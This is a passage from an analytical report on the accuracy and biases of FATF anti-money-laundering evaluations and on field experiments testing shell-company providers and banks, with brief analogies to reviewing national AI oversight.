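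The American report covers a law that the government had cut back. According to Pycraft, the United States originally intended about 32 million companies to report their real owners, but later limited the duty to foreign companies, an estimated 11,667 a year. The assessors found that the country had not shown the narrower rule to be proportionate to its risks. They graded the relevant Recommendations partially compliant and the outcome low, the same effectiveness grade as in 2016. Because the law and the result were both poor, grading them separately added little to what one set of grades would have shown.

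Fifth-round technical grades still benefit from years of follow-up. Under the procedures outlined in the stocktake, assessors re-examine a country's laws only where it has changed them, so its earlier repairs carry over, but it has to show effectiveness afresh. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* (2026) points out that the FATF revises its standards and that fifth-round assessors apply the updated ones. This puts some downward pressure on technical grades. Still, a country that has had ten years to correct its statutes should do well on them, which may be one reason why Austria and Malaysia have such high technical grades.

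States that set up an AI review could avoid some of these difficulties by publishing the date of every grade and re-grading laws and results at the same time. Otherwise, a government that amended its AI law after a poor report would soon seem to have a wide gap between law and practice, even if its regulator had also improved.

### Do rich countries get better grades?

*Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (Littrell, 2021) finds that small island states with black majorities are at a disadvantage in the grades. Charles Littrell is an official at the Central Bank of The Bahamas, a country of this type whose own system the FATF's network grades. The paper gives his personal views, not the bank's.

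Littrell converted the grades of the 106 jurisdictions with a fourth-round evaluation by April 2021 into numbers, giving worse grades disproportionately more weight, and ranked the jurisdictions separately on technical compliance and effectiveness. Eighteen of the 26 jurisdictions in the best quarter for effectiveness had white majorities. Of the 23 black-majority jurisdictions, 15 were in the worst quarter and only Bermuda was in the top half.

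Counts like these cannot separate race from wealth, because all the poorest countries in the sample have black majorities. Littrell therefore ran regressions on the 61 jurisdictions with white or black majorities, to estimate how each characteristic is associated with rank when the others are held constant. The effectiveness regression also holds technical rank constant, so it compares countries whose laws received similar grades.

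| Characteristic | Technical rank, of 106 | Effectiveness rank, of 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the income per person | 4 places better (could be chance) | 5 places better |
| An economy twice as large | 4 places better | 1 place better (could be chance) |
| Small island | 19 places better (could be chance) | 20 places worse |
| Black majority | 8 places worse (could be chance) | 22 places worse |
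| United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand | 57 places worse | 18 places better (could be chance) |

"Could be chance" means the estimate misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The figures for income and size are Littrell's coefficients, converted to show the effect of a doubling. A country with ten times another's income per person would rank about 17 places higher on effectiveness, all else equal. A small island with a black majority would rank 42 places lower than a country with neither characteristic. Large economies do well on effectiveness mostly because they tend to be rich, since size alone makes almost no difference.

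Littrell finds persuasive evidence of bias in the effectiveness grades but not in the technical ones, and adds that a racial difference in the grades is not the same as racism. Littrell also admits that running regressions with up to six variables on 61 countries could be criticized as torturing the data. The estimate for the English-speaking former colonies is based on only four countries, which stand out mainly because their technical ranks are so low. The United States, for example, ranked 77th on laws and 4th on effectiveness.

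Real differences in capacity could alone make wealth matter more for results than for laws. A poor country can copy a good statute from a neighbour in a few months, but it needs years to train investigators and build courts that can handle a complicated fraud. Income per person is only a rough measure of this capacity. Poor record-keeping would also lower the grade for results, because the assessed country has to prove them. Bias would have the same effect, since assessors have more room for opinion when they grade results.

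FATF membership complicates the racial estimate further. None of the 23 black-majority jurisdictions in the sample was a member, compared with 20 of the 38 white-majority ones, and the regressions do not control for membership. Members do much better on effectiveness, as the stocktake shows, perhaps because they have more experience of the process or stronger institutions, or because assessors grade them more leniently. Some of the 22 places that Littrell attributes to a black majority may be due to one of these causes instead.

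The estimate for small islands may also reflect timing. Vanuatu ranked 9th on technical compliance and 102nd on effectiveness, and the Cayman Islands ranked 4th and 74th. A country would show this gap if it had fixed its laws after a bad evaluation but still had its old effectiveness grades. Littrell does not separate original technical grades from later ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the islands' disadvantage comes from timing.

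Littrell also argues that the grades do not match where the money is. More than 90% of the world's financial and property wealth is in the United States, Western Europe, China and Japan, and Littrell argues that most dirty money goes to the same places, citing media coverage, fines on banks and early results from field experiments, which a later section describes. Littrell admits that much of this evidence is anecdotal, and that illicit money could still be a larger share of finance in poorer countries. This is a good reason to doubt some of the high grades of rich countries, because the FATF's own method requires them to control the larger risks they face. It is much weaker evidence that a small island with a low grade deserved a higher one.

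Wealthier countries did not always get better grades in the first fifth-round results. Belgium and Austria, both wealthy, have the fewest satisfactory effectiveness grades, and Serbia is well ahead of them. But none of the eight countries is poor or has a black majority, so the results cannot be used to test Littrell's main findings.

On balance, the evidence supports a strong association between countries' wealth and their effectiveness grades, but it doesn't show how much of that association reflects real differences in effectiveness. In a review of AI oversight, governments with low grades would also object that the grades were undeserved, especially if most of the assessors came from the few countries with large testing institutes.

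### Whether the effectiveness grades are accurate

Separate effectiveness grades are useful mainly if they differ from the technical ones. In *Comparing Sovereign Debt Rating Consistency with Sovereign AML Rating Accuracy*, Littrell and O'Brien (2019) ranked 75 jurisdictions on both and found a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. Littrell found a correlation of 0.45 in a larger sample in 2021. Countries with better laws thus tend to get better effectiveness grades, but there are many exceptions.

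A moderate correlation does not show that the effectiveness grades are right. If assessors took each country's technical rank and moved it up or down according to how impressive its officials seemed at interview, the two rankings would still correlate moderately, but the differences between them would reflect only those impressions. Harsh assessors could also produce a large gap between the technical and effectiveness grades of a country whose laws worked well.

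Littrell and O'Brien compare this with the ratings that Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch give to government debt. The agencies' ratings agree almost perfectly, with correlations of about 0.98. More importantly, investors can check the ratings against what happened, because borrowers either repay or default. Among American public-sector borrowers rated by Moody's, none in the top two categories defaulted within ten years, compared with 0.5% of those rated BBB and 28% rated B or lower.

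Money laundering has no equivalent of the default rate, because nobody knows how much occurs in each country. The study's nearest thing to an outside check is a US State Department list of major money-laundering countries. Oddly, the list includes 51% of the jurisdictions in the better half on effectiveness and only 36% of those in the worse half. This is weak evidence against the grades, since the State Department says that a listing does not mean a country's efforts are poor. A large financial centre could belong on the list and still supervise its banks well.

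Even prosecution figures are hard to interpret. The United States and the United Kingdom ranked highest for effectiveness in the 2019 study, and each records thousands of money-laundering prosecutions and confiscations a year. Littrell and O'Brien suggest that a lawyer might see this as effectiveness, but an economist would see countries "awash in dirty money". Statistics based on the grades alone cannot show which view is right. That would require a measure of laundering, or of how easily a launderer can operate, from a source other than the assessors.

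## Whether the FATF's outcomes are really outcomes

The researchers who have studied the FATF's method most closely also had no outside measure of money laundering. They examined whether assessors grade outcomes at all. Their main complaint is that many of the "outcomes" describe officials' work, which nobody has linked to a fall in crime.

### Evidence from the third round

*Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2014) is the most detailed study, but it covers the third round, before effectiveness had its own grades. It examines evaluations that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) carried out under the FATF's rules. The IMF gave the researchers access to its staff and internal papers but did not fund the work. They held more than 65 interviews in the IMF's legal department and reviewed its reports on eleven countries. Four of these (Armenia, Germany, Mauritius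 and the Netherlands) let them read confidential drafts and correspondence, and they visited all but Armenia.

The four countries were willing to open their files, so they are not a representative sample, and the researchers did not check whether any grade was right. But Germany and the Netherlands are rich and have capable officials and good statistics. If evaluators lacked evidence there, they probably lacked it in most other countries too.

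The third-round rules did not specify clearly what a country should achieve. Assessors checked whether it had passed the laws, set up the agencies and put them to work. In 2008, for example, assessors rated Mauritius only partially compliant on supervision for technical reasons, such as regulations that were not explicit enough about money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses. They did not have to find out whether anyone was laundering much money through these businesses. Everyone assumed that following the rules would reduce laundering, but Halliday and colleagues found no serious research showing that countries with better grades had smaller laundering problems.

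The evidence behind the grades was also poor. When the IMF surveyed 48 member states, only 21% had an estimate of the total proceeds of crime, and only 31% had figures on the number of suspected laundering cases. Reports of suspicious transactions are easy to count, but the totals are hard to compare across countries. Some countries tell banks to report any doubt at all, while others expect the bank to look into it first, so a country with ten times as many reports may just have a lower threshold. Assessors also relied mainly on government officials to choose which private firms they met, so officials could steer assessors towards satisfied firms.

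Many of the assessors were new to the job. People in the system told the researchers informally that about 80% of third-round assessors took part in only one evaluation. IMF staff and country officials said that these one-time assessors often did less than their share of the work, and that the quality of what they did varied. The turnover is partly a consequence of peer review, since experts borrowed from other governments have jobs to go back to. A permanent staff would be more experienced, but its members would no longer be peers. Some assessors also complained that the plenaries, where member governments approve the reports, had set aside their professional judgment for political reasons.

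No international organisation had made a substantial effort to compare the system's costs with its benefits. Each evaluation cost the IMF more than $300,000. Mauritius, with 1.3 million people, had 25 posts in its unit for analysing suspicious transactions, a large share of its resources for financial regulation. The controls also affected people who had nothing to do with crime. Western banks were closing the accounts of companies that sent migrants' money to Somalia, where families depended on about $1.3 billion of it a year. Experienced assessors reported that authoritarian rulers had used the controls against their opponents.

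Later estimates of the costs are rough but much larger. In Halliday, Levi and Reuter's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2019), a compliance director at a major international bank guesses that the controls cost that bank alone about $2 billion a year. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, a group of public authorities, companies and researchers, puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year in *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026). It adds that the preventive effect is not measured. To judge whether the whole system is worth the money, an analyst would have to know what would happen without it. Halliday and colleagues considered this too ambitious and suggested comparing costs and benefits for one major part at a time.

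### Predictions for the fourth round

In the same 2014 study, Halliday and colleagues considered the 2013 Methodology, which assessors had not yet used. They thought that separate effectiveness grades were an advance, because a country could no longer hide poor results behind good laws. But they expected assessors to have great trouble finding evidence of outcomes, and feared that "processes will become proxies for outcome measures". They also expected governments under pressure to supply figures to produce ones that looked more reliable than they were. They thought that the effectiveness grades would probably be harsher than the technical ones and that governments would often dispute them, because several of the outcomes had no agreed test.

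The 2022 stocktake showed that effectiveness grades did turn out much harsher. Much of the evidence on the prediction about processes comes from the three researchers who made it, and they may have been inclined to find that they were right. In *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) found that evaluators had made few efforts to collect qualitative evidence or to analyse any of their evidence seriously. In their 2019 article, they found little sign in the fourth-round reports that evaluators had seriously measured effectiveness.

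### Outputs labelled as outcomes

Ron Pol, a researcher on policy effectiveness, separately reached a similar conclusion. In *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, Pol (2018) compared the FATF's method with the principles used to evaluate public policy, and argued that the FATF had called outputs and activities "outcomes". Pol thinks the proper measure is whether crime does less harm.

Pol's criticism of the 2013 Methodology is easy to check against the text, which has six core issues for supervision (Immediate Outcome 3) and four for confiscation (Immediate Outcome 8). The table sorts these ten issues into outputs and outcomes.

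| Core issue, in plain words | Output or outcome? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervision** | | |
| Licensing keeps criminals from owning or running firms | Outcome | It concerns who ends up in control of the firms |
| Supervisors understand which sectors and firms carry the most risk | Output | Knowledge changes nothing until someone acts on it |
| Supervisors check firms according to risk | Output | Inspections are the supervisors' own work |
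| Supervisors order corrections and impose penalties that deter | Output | Deterrence would be an outcome, but the core issue is about applying the penalties |
| Supervisors can show that their work affects firms' compliance | Outcome | Firms behave differently |
| Supervisors promote firms' understanding of their duties and risks | Output | It concerns guidance and training, which firms may ignore |
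| **Confiscation** | | |
| The authorities make confiscation a policy objective | Output | A policy is at most a product of government |
| The authorities confiscate criminal property, including property moved abroad | Output | Courts and investigators do this themselves |
| Customs officers confiscate undeclared cash at the border | Output | The same applies |
| Confiscations match the country's risks and priorities | Output | This makes the outputs better chosen |

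Only two of the ten are outcomes, so Pol is largely right about both areas. Some of the ten are hard to classify, though. If the authorities confiscate a fraudster's house and use it to repay the victims, the victims would notice the change. Counting confiscations as outcomes would raise the total to four.

Real outcomes are easier to find in the Methodology's descriptions of an effective system. Halliday and colleagues collected several in 2014, including making a country unattractive to criminals, dissuading potential offenders and reducing the flow of money to terrorists. They urged the FATF to define how to measure them. Assessors are supposed to judge a country against these descriptions, but the core issues they must answer are mostly about officials' work.

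The FATF has a partial answer to Pol. Its Methodology warns assessors that a lot of activity may do little good, and many core issues are about whether the activity suits the country's risks. Inspections of the riskiest banks are better evidence of an outcome than the total number of inspections, though both are outputs.

Assessors also have to rely on judgment because they cannot measure harm directly. Pol's preferred measure is closer to impact than to an outcome. Levi and colleagues share many of Pol's criticisms, but they found no credible estimates of the amount laundered or of most of the harms that the controls are meant to prevent, and concluded that reductions in these were not a plausible measure of outcomes. The lack of estimates is a good reason to grade outputs, but not to call them outcomes, because many readers will take "substantial effectiveness" to mean less laundering.

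The United Kingdom shows that a government can do a lot without getting the result it wants. The FATF's 2018 evaluation rated the country's supervision as moderately effective, partly because some of the bodies supervising lawyers and accountants understood the risks much better than others. *I Know it When I See it*, a commentary by Kathryn Westmore for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, lists what followed. The government set up an office to oversee the 22 supervisory bodies, public agencies released a joint strategy, and the Treasury consulted on reform. The new office reported that supervision had improved but was still not good enough. Westmore comments that the number of reports, strategies and consultations does not measure effectiveness.

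States that write core issues for an AI review could make the same mistake by asking only which models an institute tests, and not whether developers fix the faults it finds.

### The missing denominator

Confiscation figures are precise but hard to interpret without knowing how much money criminals made. Suppose a country confiscates $10 million in one year and $20 million five years later. The table shows two things that might have happened to crime in the meantime.

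| | First year | Five years later, if crime grew | Five years later, if crime shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscated | $10 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Proceeds of crime | $1 billion | $4 billion | $500 million |
| Share confiscated | 1% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Left to criminals | $990 million | $3.98 billion | $480 million |

In both versions confiscations doubled, and the government would report the same success to its assessors. But in the first version, the share confiscated fell by half and criminals kept about four times as much money as before. The authorities see only the top row. They cannot work out the other two rows without the second, which is the denominator for the share confiscated. A fall in confiscations is just as ambiguous, because investigators may have become lazy or there may have been less left to confiscate.

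Even a good estimate of criminal proceeds would not show how much money criminals launder. Halliday and colleagues note in the 2019 article that most offenders, apart from the most successful, spend most of their proceeds immediately. A bank's controls are unlikely to catch cash that a dealer spends on rent and meals.

Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) nevertheless estimates that the controls have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the criminal funds recovered. The impact figure depends on an estimate of criminal proceeds, which Levi and colleagues consider unreliable, and Pol warns that the data are poorly validated and the findings not definitive. The cost comparison leaves out any crime that the controls prevented.

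Even if criminals earned only a tenth of what Pol assumes, the impact would still be under 1%, so governments probably take only a small share of criminal money. But to grade a country's progress, assessors would need to know whether its share rose or fell between two evaluations, and these estimates are too rough for that.

AI oversight has a similar problem. Reviewers could count the models that developers release, but not those with dangerous flaws that nobody has found. If a testing institute reported twice as many flaws as the year before, its tests might have improved or the models might have more flaws.

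### From good grades to less crime

Even if assessors judged every core issue correctly, a high grade would show a reduction in crime only if the activities they assess reduce it. Charities and think tanks use the term "theory of change" for an account of how their work leads to their goal. In RUSI's *What's the Point of the Financial Action Task Force Standards?*, Tom Keatinge, director of the think tank's Centre for Finance and Security, looks for such a theory in the FATF's High-Level Objective, which ends "thereby strengthening financial sector integrity and contributing to safety and security".

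Keatinge argues that the FATF uses the word "thereby" for a step it never explains. The 2022 stocktake never uses the phrase "financial integrity", and it mentions security only in the name of the UN Security Council. Keatinge credits the FATF with useful laws, better institutions and greater awareness of dirty money, but adds that some countries with excellent overall results are still central to global money laundering. The commentary does not name these countries, so the claim is hard to check. Keatinge would like the FATF to adopt a new objective of supporting efforts to reduce the harm from crime and terrorism.

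Some defenders of the system would say this expects too much, because the controls are meant to combat laundering, not crime. In an article for the New Zealand news site interest.co.nz, Pol calls this the usual response to the tiny share of criminal money that governments recover, and points out that the industry often claims to detect and prevent crime. The defence also fits poorly with the FATF's own objective, which includes safety and security.

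Even with perfect statistics, it would be hard to tell whether a country's controls caused its results. In the 2014 study, Halliday and colleagues distinguished between reaching a goal for any reason and reaching it because of the controls. If a drug gang moves abroad after a quarrel with its suppliers, the country it left may have less laundering even though supervisors there did nothing new. Of the ten core issues in the table above, only the one about supervisors' effect on firms' compliance directly requires evidence of cause, and that effect is on firms rather than criminals.

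A large criminal case can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In August 2023, Singapore announced a multi-billion-dollar money-laundering case involving several banks. IFC Review's *What Does Success Look Like In The Fight Against Financial Crime?* observes that the case could mean the system worked, because the authorities found the scheme, or that it failed, because nobody prevented it. Nobody knows how much more money would have come through with weaker controls. Assessors would face the same uncertainty if an AI regulator uncovered a dangerous model after its release.

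### Domestic constraints as causes

Assessors who cannot show what caused a good result may also misjudge what caused a bad one. In *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations*, Federici (2026) examines the fourth-round reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico and argues that the assessors treated crucial domestic factors as background conditions when they were causes of poor results. In Federici's view, this leads to unrealistic expectations and weakens the measures countries take.

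How assessors treat court delays could change what they recommend. In a hypothetical country, money-laundering trials take twelve years, and witnesses often die or disappear before the verdict. Assessors who treat the courts as background describe the delays in an opening chapter, find few convictions, and recommend more prosecutions. The country hires more prosecutors, who bring more cases to the same courts, and trials take even longer. Assessors who treat the delays as a cause of the few convictions would recommend fixing the courts first.

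The Methodology already lets assessors name weak institutions as a possible cause of poor results, so Federici's criticism applies mainly to how assessors use the Methodology. Three reports from one region cannot show how common the problem is.

Halliday and colleagues had found much the same in the third round. The rules at that time listed conditions such as efficient courts and efforts against corruption, but assessors hardly used them in their reports. The researchers thought perhaps half the world's countries lacked the basic conditions for controlling money laundering effectively. They proposed giving each group of similar countries its own recommendations, and letting a country reach the same result by a different method if that suited it better.

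Many people in the FATF's network opposed giving different countries different recommendations, because every government had agreed to the same standard and none should be excused from it. They also argued that laws and agencies created now could become useful once the courts and police improved. Halliday and colleagues accepted that this was possible but thought that laws everyone ignores might cause cynicism instead.

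Bello (2026) offers a more political explanation in *Soft Law, Hard Consequences*, an article published by Oxford's Centre for Socio-Legal Studies. For more than a decade after the FATF began grading effectiveness, no country got the highest grade for revealing who really owns companies, although several got it for their use of financial intelligence. Investigators need ownership records to reach politically connected people. Bello suggests that powerful interests may sustain the gap between laws and results, in which case stronger laws and better training might not close it.

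The pattern fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that ownership is harder to trace than financial intelligence is to use. Austria's recent high grade on company ownership suggests that the obstacle, whatever it is, can be overcome. Bello presents the idea as a subject of continuing research.

### Criticisms that the 2022 revision answered

The 2022 revision dealt best with complaints about priorities. IMF staff and country officials had told Halliday and colleagues that third-round reports ran to as many as 600 pages and gave little help in deciding what to fix first. The new Roadmaps and the focus on the largest risks should help countries decide. Keatinge found the plans for the new round reasonable, but still remote from the harm financial crime does.

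The revision partly addressed the complaint about outputs. The new Immediate Outcome 3 also covers firms' own conduct, so the grade depends more on whether banks check their customers and report suspicious activity, which are outcomes of supervision.

Pol's main objection still stands, because most of the eleven outcomes have the same definitions as before. Westmore notes that effective supervision is still ultimately supposed to discourage criminals and reduce laundering, but no one has supplied the missing denominator. The revision also does not require assessors to weigh a country's costs against its benefits. The FATF's training alone would not give assessors the experience they would gain from a second or third evaluation.

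Assessors could get some direct evidence without knowing how much money criminals launder. In 2014, Halliday and colleagues suggested that assessors try to exchange money or open an account without the required documents, to see whether staff would stop them. No mutual evaluation had used such a test by the time of the 2019 article.

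## Field experiments that tested the rules directly

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested firms by posing as customers and asking for a company whose real owner nobody can trace, which the FATF's standards forbid. Their results do not depend on government statistics or interviews with officials, so they are probably the best outside check on whether firms follow the FATF's rules.

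A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account, own a house and move money. Most shell companies are legal and harmless. But if nobody recorded who owns one, police who trace stolen money to it can trace it no further. Corporate service providers, the law firms and specialist businesses that set up companies for customers, are best placed to record the owner. Many charge only a few hundred dollars.

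### How the experiment worked

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman report on 7,466 email requests to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. No complete list of providers exists because many countries do not license them, so the researchers searched the web for firms in every country. They found 1,785 in the United States, 444 in other OECD countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries. They ran a separate experiment on most of the American firms.

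The researchers invented 21 consultants and gave each an email account. Every consultant wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit legal liability and keep business confidential. In nearly every email, the consultant asked what the company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed.

In the placebo version, which served as the baseline, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. Other versions added a sign of risk or a piece of information:

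- **Corruption:** the consultant lived in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and advised on government purchasing.
- **Terrorism:** the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.
- **International rules:** the email mentioned that the FATF requires identification.
- **Penalties:** the email also mentioned that breaking the rules could lead to penalties. For American firms, it named the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, as the enforcer.
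- **Premium:** the consultant offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the groups of providers were alike on average. Any difference in their replies too large to be due to chance must therefore have come from the wording.

Providers that did not answer got a reminder after about a week. Two people classified each reply separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. A reply was compliant if the provider asked for a certified copy of an official photo ID, and partially compliant if it asked for weaker identification, such as an ordinary scan, which is easier to fake. It was non-compliant if the provider offered a company without asking for any identification. The other two categories were refusal and no response.

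The researchers bought nothing, so a provider might have asked for more documents later, but this seems unlikely. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports that Sharman followed 45 firms to the final step in an earlier study, and none changed its requirements.

### Which providers followed the rules

Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none at all. Most emails got no reply, so only about 9% of all requests led to an offer of an untraceable company. Outside the separate American experiment, a customer would have needed to write to 12 providers on average to get such an offer, which is not much of an obstacle for a criminal.

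Allred and colleagues analysed part of the same experiment, covering 2,280 emails to 1,639 providers in 176 countries. All the consultants in this part came from the eight low-risk countries. The table shows what happened to requests in each group of countries.

| Result | Tax havens | OECD countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified photo identification | 37% | 13% | 10% |
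| Asked for weaker identification | 19% | 14% | 17% |
| Asked for no photo identification | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| Refused | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Did not reply | 33% | 47% | 56% |

Providers in tax havens were almost three times as likely as those in OECD countries to ask for certified identification, and much less likely to ask for no identification. Findley and colleagues also conclude that poor countries did better than rich ones, and that enforcement must therefore be fairly cheap. The evidence for this is weaker, because providers in developing countries were less likely than those in OECD countries to ask for no identification, but also less likely to ask for certified documents.

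The United States did especially badly. In the separate American experiment, about 41% of the providers that replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international experiment, and only 10 of 1,722 asked for certified documents. The United States did not require providers to be licensed at the time.

Allred and colleagues suggest that tax havens did well because they depend on selling shell companies and had much to lose if the FATF blacklisted them. *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief from the research network EGAP, concludes that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit providers. Nobody assigned regulation to countries at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. But if these explanations are right, FATF pressure can change what firms do, at least in small countries that fear it.

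The results are less reliable for single countries. Jersey Finance, which represents the island's finance industry, points out that the researchers recorded no breach there. But the published ranking includes countries that received as few as 25 requests. Even if providers in such a country offered untraceable companies as often as the international average, the researchers would have about a one in nine chance of recording no breach.

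### What changed when the email mentioned rules or risk

The table shows the international results for each version of the email.

| Version | Did not reply | Asked for certified identification | Asked for no identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 45% | 19% | 8.7% |
| International rules | 49% | 17% | 9.0% |
| Penalties | 50% | 16% | 7.6% |
| Premium | 50% | 14% | 6.0% |
| Corruption | 54% | 15% | 8.9% |
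| Terrorism | 58% | 15% | 5.4% |

Telling providers about the FATF's rules made no significant difference. Allred and colleagues report that about 70% said in a later survey that they had been unaware of the international standards, but learning about them was apparently not enough to change what providers did. Mentioning the IRS had a clearer effect on American firms, where offers without identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6% of requests. Firms may care more about a national authority that can punish them than about an international body they have barely heard of.

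With the premium, fewer providers asked for certified documents, but offers without any identification also fell. The second drop could be due to chance.

The researchers describe providers as remarkably insensitive to the risk of corruption. This is partly right, because a consultant who seemed likely to be corrupt had the same chance of an untraceable company as one from Sweden. But nine percentage points more of the providers ignored the corruption email, so some of them did react. The researchers were also alarmed that fewer providers asked this customer for certified documents. Most of that fall comes from the extra silence. Among providers that replied, 33% asked for certified documents, compared with 34% for the placebo. (Such a comparison is less secure than the experiment itself, because the wording affected who replied.)

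To find out whether providers who had not replied were avoiding a suspicious customer, the researchers sent them a harmless email asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with risk. The terrorism version is a partial exception, because it raised the share of providers who did not reply by 13 points. Some providers may have been following official guidance, which treated such charities as a risk, and others may have been prejudiced against the customer. The researchers could not use the emails to distinguish between these motives.

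### Comparing conduct with the FATF's grades

Allred and colleagues compared providers' conduct in just over 100 countries with the countries' FATF grades on three Recommendations. Two cover customer checks, one by banks and the other by businesses outside finance, including providers. Grades on these two did not predict whether providers complied. The third requires authorities to be able to find out who owns a company. Grades on it did predict compliance but explained less than 4% of the variation between countries.

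These figures probably understate the connection. The average country had only about seven replies, so its compliance rate was a rough estimate. The grades also varied little. On the Recommendation that covers providers, 98% of countries had one of the two lowest grades.

More importantly, the grades came from the round before the FATF introduced separate effectiveness grades. The poor match is a reason to distrust grades for laws as a guide to conduct, but it does not show whether the newer grades are better. The newer grades match the experiment's results for the United States, which assessors gave the lowest grade for company ownership in 2016. They match less well for the Cayman Islands, where the researchers found no provider willing to sell an untraceable company. Littrell ranked the islands in the lower half on effectiveness, but that ranking covers all eleven outcomes, several of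 which have little to do with company providers.

### Whether stricter laws changed behaviour

In 2020 and 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 5,400 requests for companies. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compare both rounds with a dataset of laws in 61 jurisdictions from 1990 to 2015. The dataset covers matters such as bank secrecy, customer checks and owner registration, and combines them into a single score for each jurisdiction.

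In the first round, providers' conduct partly matched their jurisdictions' laws. Among jurisdictions with at least ten replies, the legal score for 2010 explained 17% of the variation in providers' compliance. The authors call this relatively strong, but their chart shows only about 20 jurisdictions, so chance could account for much of the relationship. The United States stood out because its providers complied far less than its laws would suggest.

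The legal data also show a burst of new laws on company ownership in 2012 and 2013, between the two rounds. If these laws had worked well, providers should have done better in the second round.

| Result | First round | 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
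| Did not reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |

Findley and colleagues conclude that practice did not improve and may have become worse. The evidence that it became worse is weak. Requests for certified documents fell by about four points, but refusals rose by as much, and a customer who is refused does not get an untraceable company either. Offers without identification rose only slightly. The researchers also searched for providers more thoroughly the second time, and some firms had closed and others had opened, so the two groups of firms were not the same.

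The experiment may also have missed part of the reform. Several governments set up public registers of company owners, but the researchers recorded only what providers asked for. Nobody verified the register entries (the British register listed an owner named Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven"), so the researchers doubt that the registers helped much.

Comparing the countries that tightened their laws most with those that changed little would be more informative, but the paper does not do this because its legal data end in 2015 and it gives only worldwide totals for the second round. Conduct might have become even worse without the reforms. Still, ten years of stricter rules produced no visible overall improvement, a poor result for a policy that governments had made a priority.

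Haberly, Shipley and Barrington (2023), in *Corruption, shell companies and financial secrecy*, drew on the same two sources and found the widest gaps between rules and practice in OECD countries. They recommend that the FATF's reviews put more weight on implementation, and that countries with the largest gaps receive more scrutiny.

### The experiment on banks

An untraceable company is of limited use to a launderer if it has no bank account. In their next experiment, described in the draft *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up a dozen real companies and asked roughly 5,000 banks to open accounts for them.

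Each company's country of registration signalled its risk. Australia and New Zealand served as the placebo, Bangladesh and Papua New Guinea suggested corruption, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested tax evasion, and Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. Some emails also cited the rules or insisted on secrecy. The stated revenue varied at random among $500,000, $3 million and $30 million, to test whether banks would take more risk for a richer customer.

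The banks answered 3,532 of 15,563 emails, or 23%. Most of the differences in risk had little effect on the answers. Requests from Pakistan and demands for secrecy led to more refusals but did not make banks more likely to ask for the owner's identification. Revenue made no significant difference. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, who expected much larger effects.

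The researchers think banks follow fixed routines when they open accounts, which leaves employees little room to judge each customer. This would explain why banks ignored both risk and reward. A bank interested only in profit should at least have preferred the customer with $30 million.

The draft calls banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". Findley, Nielson and Sharman are milder in the final version, describing banks in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. Neither description means that banks broke the basic rule. A bank that asks every company for its owner's passport treats all customers alike but still knows who they are. It may also check risky customers further after the first few emails.

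About a third of the bank replies that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the real owner's, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, an article by ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. An employee's or hired representative's passport could have satisfied these banks, leaving the owner hidden.

### What a posed customer cannot find out

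These experiments show what firms do when someone asks them to break a particular rule, but not how much money criminals launder or how many of the companies offered would have gone to criminals.

Real criminals may also get different treatment, because some have a lawyer who introduces them, a forged passport, or a nominee (a person who acts for the hidden owner). In the first study, a provider that asked for a nominee's certified passport would have counted as compliant. Nielson and Sharman later used fake customers to study nominees specifically in *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank report. The sample may also have affected the results, since the researchers wrote in English to firms they could find online. They expect firms that avoid publicity to break the rules more often, but they have not tested this.

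Much of what the FATF grades is not visible to researchers posing as customers. A few providers threatened to report the emails to the police, but the researchers could not tell whether any did. They also could not have observed how a bank monitors an open account, or whether prosecutors and courts do their jobs. The method is therefore useful for the outcomes on company ownership and customer checks, but of little use for those on convictions and confiscation.

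The researchers lied to thousands of people who had not agreed to take part, which also raises an ethical problem. A university ethics board approved the first study. The researchers argue that firms would not have admitted to breaking the rules if asked openly, and that the harm was small. They estimate that each reply took three to five minutes, so providers spent roughly 140 to 240 hours replying in total. In the bank experiment they avoided false statements, partly because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. The companies and the owner were real, but the emails did not mention the research. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, add that researchers should consider the public good and the value of holding rich and powerful actors to account.

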